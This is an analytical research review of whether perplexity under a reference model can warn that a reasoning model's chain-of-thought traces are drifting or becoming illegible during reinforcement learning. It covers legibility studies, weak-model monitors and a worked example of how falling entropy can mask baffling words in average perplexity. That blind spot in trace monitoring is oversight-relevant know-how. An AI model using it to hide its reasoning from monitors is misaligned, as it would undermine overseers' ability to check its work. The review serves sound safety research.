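Style can also change a lot without raising perplexity under the base model. The Qwen2.5-Math models initially wrote Python code for some problems and ordinary language for others, but by the end of training they had almost stopped using code. The base model already wrote in both styles, so there is no reason to expect the new mixture to have higher perplexity.

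Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, had found much the same in a smaller test. They sampled 16 responses to each of two AIME 2024 problems from Qwen2.5-7B and from a version trained by reinforcement learning. The base model assigned the trained version's responses perplexities in the lower part of the range for its own responses. They took this as evidence that the base model could already produce all the reasoning the trained version used. Low perplexity is weak support for this broad claim, because a new idea may take up only a few tokens of a long solution.

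In a separate test of how many problems each model could solve, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. The same adjustment would make the perplexity comparison more informative, since any remaining difference in average surprisal would come from the divergence between the two models. Without it, the drop in entropy typical of this training can account for the lower scores. According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B's predictions became more certain even on the text of the prompts, especially for AIME problems.

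### Early training can make traces cleaner

Part of the fall in perplexity may reflect better writing. In *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and counted three defects: badly formatted answers, garbled or repetitive text, and mixed languages. All three became much less common early in training, while accuracy was rising fastest. The tokens whose entropy fell most included "ornament" and "enraged", which have little use in a mathematics solution.

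Deng and colleagues also adjusted the training updates according to each response's perplexity, apparently measured under the policy itself rather than a fixed reference model. About 3 per cent of test responses had defects when the updates gave more weight to low-perplexity responses, compared with about 7 per cent when they gave more weight to high-perplexity ones. This suggests a link between perplexity and clean text, but the evidence is indirect, and the defects include formatting errors that wouldn't trouble a reader. The gap is also surprisingly large, given that the adjustment changed a response's weight by only 2 per cent when its log perplexity was two standard deviations from the average.

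In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to train models with rewards for incorrect answers, and measured each checkpoint's perplexity on the full text of benchmark items. Perplexity rose for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500, and for Llama and OLMo models. Because the text stayed the same while the model changed, the result doesn't show how the models' own traces would score. It is closer to drift as Sullivan and Koller define it.

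### Reports of unreadable traces

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, is the usual example of traces becoming harder to read. DeepSeek reported that its traces were hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. According to Sullivan and Koller, a penalty for mixing languages made the traces more readable but reduced performance. They also point out that bilingual people switch languages, so it isn't clear how much of the switching counts as drift.

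Sullivan and Koller reproduce a stranger fragment of GPT-5's reasoning from a METR evaluation, with stray quotation marks and the line "Ear illusions." A reference model would probably assign it very high surprisal, but the perplexity of the whole trace would depend on how much of it looks like that. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The unintelligibility is ours* says that almost all transcripts from OpenAI's o3 contain some odd wording, and that it is more common on difficult science questions than in tests for scheming.

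In the broadest survey, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) tested 14 models. DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their traces, then gave coherent final answers. Claude models wrote more legible traces. Within a family of similarly trained models, larger ones tended to write less legible traces, and legibility fell on harder questions. Cutting traces off where they became illegible reduced accuracy by 53 per cent, which suggested that the models were using the illegible text.

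The result for R1 now looks mostly like a technical fault. Jose used GPT-4o to grade the illegibility of three R1 traces for each of 100 GPQA Diamond questions, which were asked without the answer options. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated this with the same code and grader but got R1's responses from a different hosting company. Higher scores mean less legible traces.

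| | Original host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more (%) | 20.3 | 0 |
| Correct answers (%) | 36.6 | 40.5 |

No trace from the second host scored above 5. On the questions where the original traces were least legible, 78 per cent of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48 per cent of the second host's. The gibberish was therefore no more useful for solving problems than readable reasoning would have been.

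Jose agreed in the comments that bad hosting had contaminated the results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He still thought the models got some use out of the illegible text, which can be true even if clear text would have been more useful. He suspected that the QwQ results were less sensitive to the host, but wasn't confident. He also mentioned feedback that the grader had inflated the scores of some traces that were legible but hard to follow.

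R1's own probabilities could have revealed the fault. DeepSeek has published the model's weights, so one can run a working copy over the traces and compare their actual surprisal with the expected surprisal, as Mudireddy and colleagues did with other models. Random words from a damaged copy would have far higher surprisal than expected. The text would also have had high perplexity under an unrelated reference model, but that could have meant either a strange policy or a broken server.

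### Sullivan and Koller's experiment

Sullivan and Koller compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They trained three base models, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, with each method, and repeated each combination with five random seeds, for a total of 30 runs.

To measure legibility, they cut each trace at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length. Three small chat models then predicted the final answer from each partial trace, without seeing the problem. A prediction counted if it matched the policy's answer, even if that answer was wrong. A trace was more legible if the chat models predicted that answer more often and from earlier cuts.

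In the table, a negative legibility figure means that traces from reinforcement learning were less legible than those from supervised training. Each figure is the area between the two legibility curves. Its size depends on the spacing of the cut-off points, so the signs and the comparisons between models are more useful than the absolute values.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after reinforcement learning (%) | 23 | 12 | 79 |
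| Accuracy after supervised training (%) | 32 | 24 | 63 |
| Legibility difference, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Legibility difference, similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Legibility to the other runs, best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |

The gap in legibility remained when the accuracies were close. This matters because Llama and Gemma were more accurate with supervised training, and a reader might find a model easier to follow if it makes fewer mistakes.

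Sullivan and Koller explain the difference between models by how new the task was to each. After answering a question, the base models went on to invent and answer further questions, and the grading counted only the last answer. Qwen's last answer was right on 20 per cent of problems, but its first answer was right on another 41 per cent. Learning to stop would have brought it to about 61 per cent, most of the way to its final 79. The same sum gives 8 per cent for Llama, which reached 23 after training, and 3 per cent for Gemma, which reached 12. Llama and Gemma had to learn something new, and in Sullivan and Koller's account their wording drifted as they did so.

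The last row of the table tests whether separate runs drift in the same direction. For each run, the reference models were the other four runs of the same model with the same kind of training. Llama and Gemma runs trained by reinforcement learning predicted one another's traces less well than the supervised runs did, so each seems to have drifted in its own direction. If that holds for larger models, a developer can't assume that another run of the same model will predict a policy's traces well.

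The novelty explanation fits the results, but it rests on only three models, and Qwen differs from the other two in ways besides its familiarity with the task, such as its much higher accuracy throughout. Gemma's legibility also fell less than Llama's, although Gemma started with lower accuracy. Sullivan and Koller suggest that Gemma succeeded too rarely to receive much training signal. That is plausible, but it means the novelty explanation doesn't predict that drift simply rises with difficulty.

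The reader test also depends on how early a trace starts calculating, not only on its wording. In several of the published examples, the traces from reinforcement learning restate the facts of the problem before calculating, while the supervised traces calculate straight away. A reader who sees only the first half of each trace will guess the answer correctly more often from the supervised traces, even if both kinds are equally clear when complete.

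The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and could write no more than 256 tokens. Sullivan and Koller found only one dataset that all three models could learn by both methods, and they acknowledge that the drift was much milder than in some frontier models' traces. To check that the traces mattered, they replaced traces with ones of similar length from other problems, which made the original answer much less probable in nearly every run.

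### Why they used readers instead of likelihood

Sullivan and Koller define drift as a KL divergence but never estimate it, because they have no access to the true distribution of human language and consider the full divergence between two language models intractable. They use legibility to three chat models as a proxy instead. Those models may have drifted from human language too, but Sullivan and Koller argue that three different models are very unlikely to have drifted in the same way.

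They could still have compared drift between runs by having each trained policy score the written solutions that come with GSM8K. But the supervised runs had trained on solutions of this kind, so they would almost certainly have shown less drift, however the legibility of their traces had changed.

Scoring the policies' traces under the three chat models, or better, under the base models, would have been a fairer test. It would have shown whether perplexity rose in the Llama and Gemma runs, where legibility fell, and stayed level in the Qwen runs, where legibility didn't fall. The code is public, so someone could still run this test with little effort.

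### Whether a weaker model can use the trace

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) test whether a trace helps a weaker model solve the problem. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open reasoning models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from a law school admissions test. Two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, received progressively longer parts of each trace and tried to finish the problem. The paper defines a trace's transfer utility as the two models' average accuracy across these lengths.

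This measure penalises missing steps, which a score for wording can't detect. A trace containing only "the answer is 5" is fluent and concise but has no reasoning. A weak model can copy the answer from it without learning how to reach it, so Roytburg and colleagues also measure whether accuracy rises gradually along the trace or all at once.

More accurate reasoning models tended to have lower transfer utility, with a rank correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models and ranked eleventh for transfer, but Kimi-K2-Thinking was also among the most accurate and ranked first. Longer traces generally transferred better. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 wrote long, repetitive traces that small models could use well, though a reader might find them tedious.

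Transfer utility also predicted how well weak monitors could check a trace. When a larger model planted errors in mathematical traces, the monitors' flags were more reliable for reasoning models with high transfer utility. With Phi-3-Mini as the monitor, the rank correlation was 0.90, or 0.84 after controlling for length. On the science questions, the relationship disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues controlled for length. They think the monitors lacked the knowledge to check the facts.

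None of this involved perplexity, but the Rank-Surprisal Ratio study described earlier scored traces from four of the same models under Qwen-2.5-7B, so the two sets of results can be roughly compared.

| Model | Average surprisal (nats) | Transfer rank out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 0.55 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.65 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.36 | 9 |

Magistral-Small's traces had the lowest surprisal of the four and were the least useful to weak models. Four models are too few to establish a correlation, and the studies used different problems and possibly different versions of Magistral-Small. Still, the table gives no evidence that ranking models by perplexity shows whose reasoning is easiest to use.

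### The missing comparison with readers

No published study appears to correlate the reference-model perplexity of reasoning traces with human ratings of the same traces. Roytburg and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bhambri and colleagues that asked people whether traces were interpretable, and several groups have separately graded traces with prompted models. Roytburg and colleagues did not have people judge the legibility of the traces in their own study, and they warn that what helps a weak model may differ from what helps a person.

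Model graders are a poor substitute for people in such a study unless someone checks them first. GPT-4o's scores for R1 seem to conflate difficult reasoning with illegible text, and the grader that Emmons and colleagues designed gave nearly every trace close to full marks. If perplexity didn't correlate with either grader's scores, the reason might be a flaw in the grader.

Perplexity varies so much with subject and length that traces should be compared within each problem and training run. If perplexity is higher on hard problems, and people also find hard problems difficult to follow, pooling all the traces would produce a sizable correlation between perplexity and reading difficulty even if perplexity were unrelated to the wording. Comparing traces from early and late in training on the same problem avoids this.

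### An early warning, or false reassurance?

The case for using perplexity as an alarm is strongest within a single training run, because the reference, the problems and the tokenizer stay fixed and the policy before reinforcement learning is a natural baseline. Random words, invented abbreviations and sudden language switches should have high surprisal under that baseline, at least at first.

However, falling entropy can hide baffling words in the average. Suppose traces start with an average surprisal of 0.8 nats per token, a perplexity of 2.23. As entropy falls, ordinary tokens drop to 0.5 nats, but one token in 50 becomes a baffling word with a surprisal of 8 nats. The average is then 0.65 nats and the perplexity 1.92, so the score has improved even though roughly one sentence in three now contains a baffling word.

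Deng and colleagues found that entropy drops quickly at first and then levels off, so it helps to take the baseline after the early drop. The same strange words then raise perplexity from 1.65 to 1.92, an increase of 16 per cent. Counting the words with a surprisal above, say, 7 nats would catch them at either stage, because thousands of predictable tokens don't dilute the count.

Neither remedy works if the words stay ordinary but their meaning changes. Sullivan and Koller give an example from a Llama model trained by reinforcement learning. The problem asks for the price of grooming a dog after a discount, and the trace repeatedly refers to the cost of the dog. Suppose the reference model gives "dog" a probability of 0.05 where "grooming" would have had 0.6. The first wrong "dog" then adds 2.5 nats more than "grooming" would have. By the third, repetition has raised the probability of "dog",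 possibly above that of "grooming", but the word still misleads a person checking the trace.

A Gemma trace is harder to interpret. In the problem, Lily made 50 friends and Amy made 20 more than Lily, and the task is to find their combined total. The trace gives Lily's total as 50 + 50 = 100, then adds 20 to get the correct answer, 120. The model may be using "Lily's total" to mean the sum before the extra 20, or it may have written something false that happened to lead to the right answer. Small models make plenty of mistakes without reinforcement learning, and one of the supervised Gemma traces includes 10 − 15 = 5. Showing that a phrase has acquired a new meaning would require finding that the policy uses it the same way across many problems.

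The evidence for drift in meaning consists of a few mild examples from very small models. The evidence that perplexity can warn of unreadable traces is even weaker, since no study has measured it while a policy's traces became unreadable. A large rise in perplexity within a run is a good reason to read the traces, but the published experiments suggest that a fall is to be expected. Running a reader test on the same checkpoints would make a steady or falling score easier to interpret. If readers can no longer tell where the traces are heading, the policy may be skipping steps or using familiar words in unfamiliar ways, and perplexity would not detect either change.
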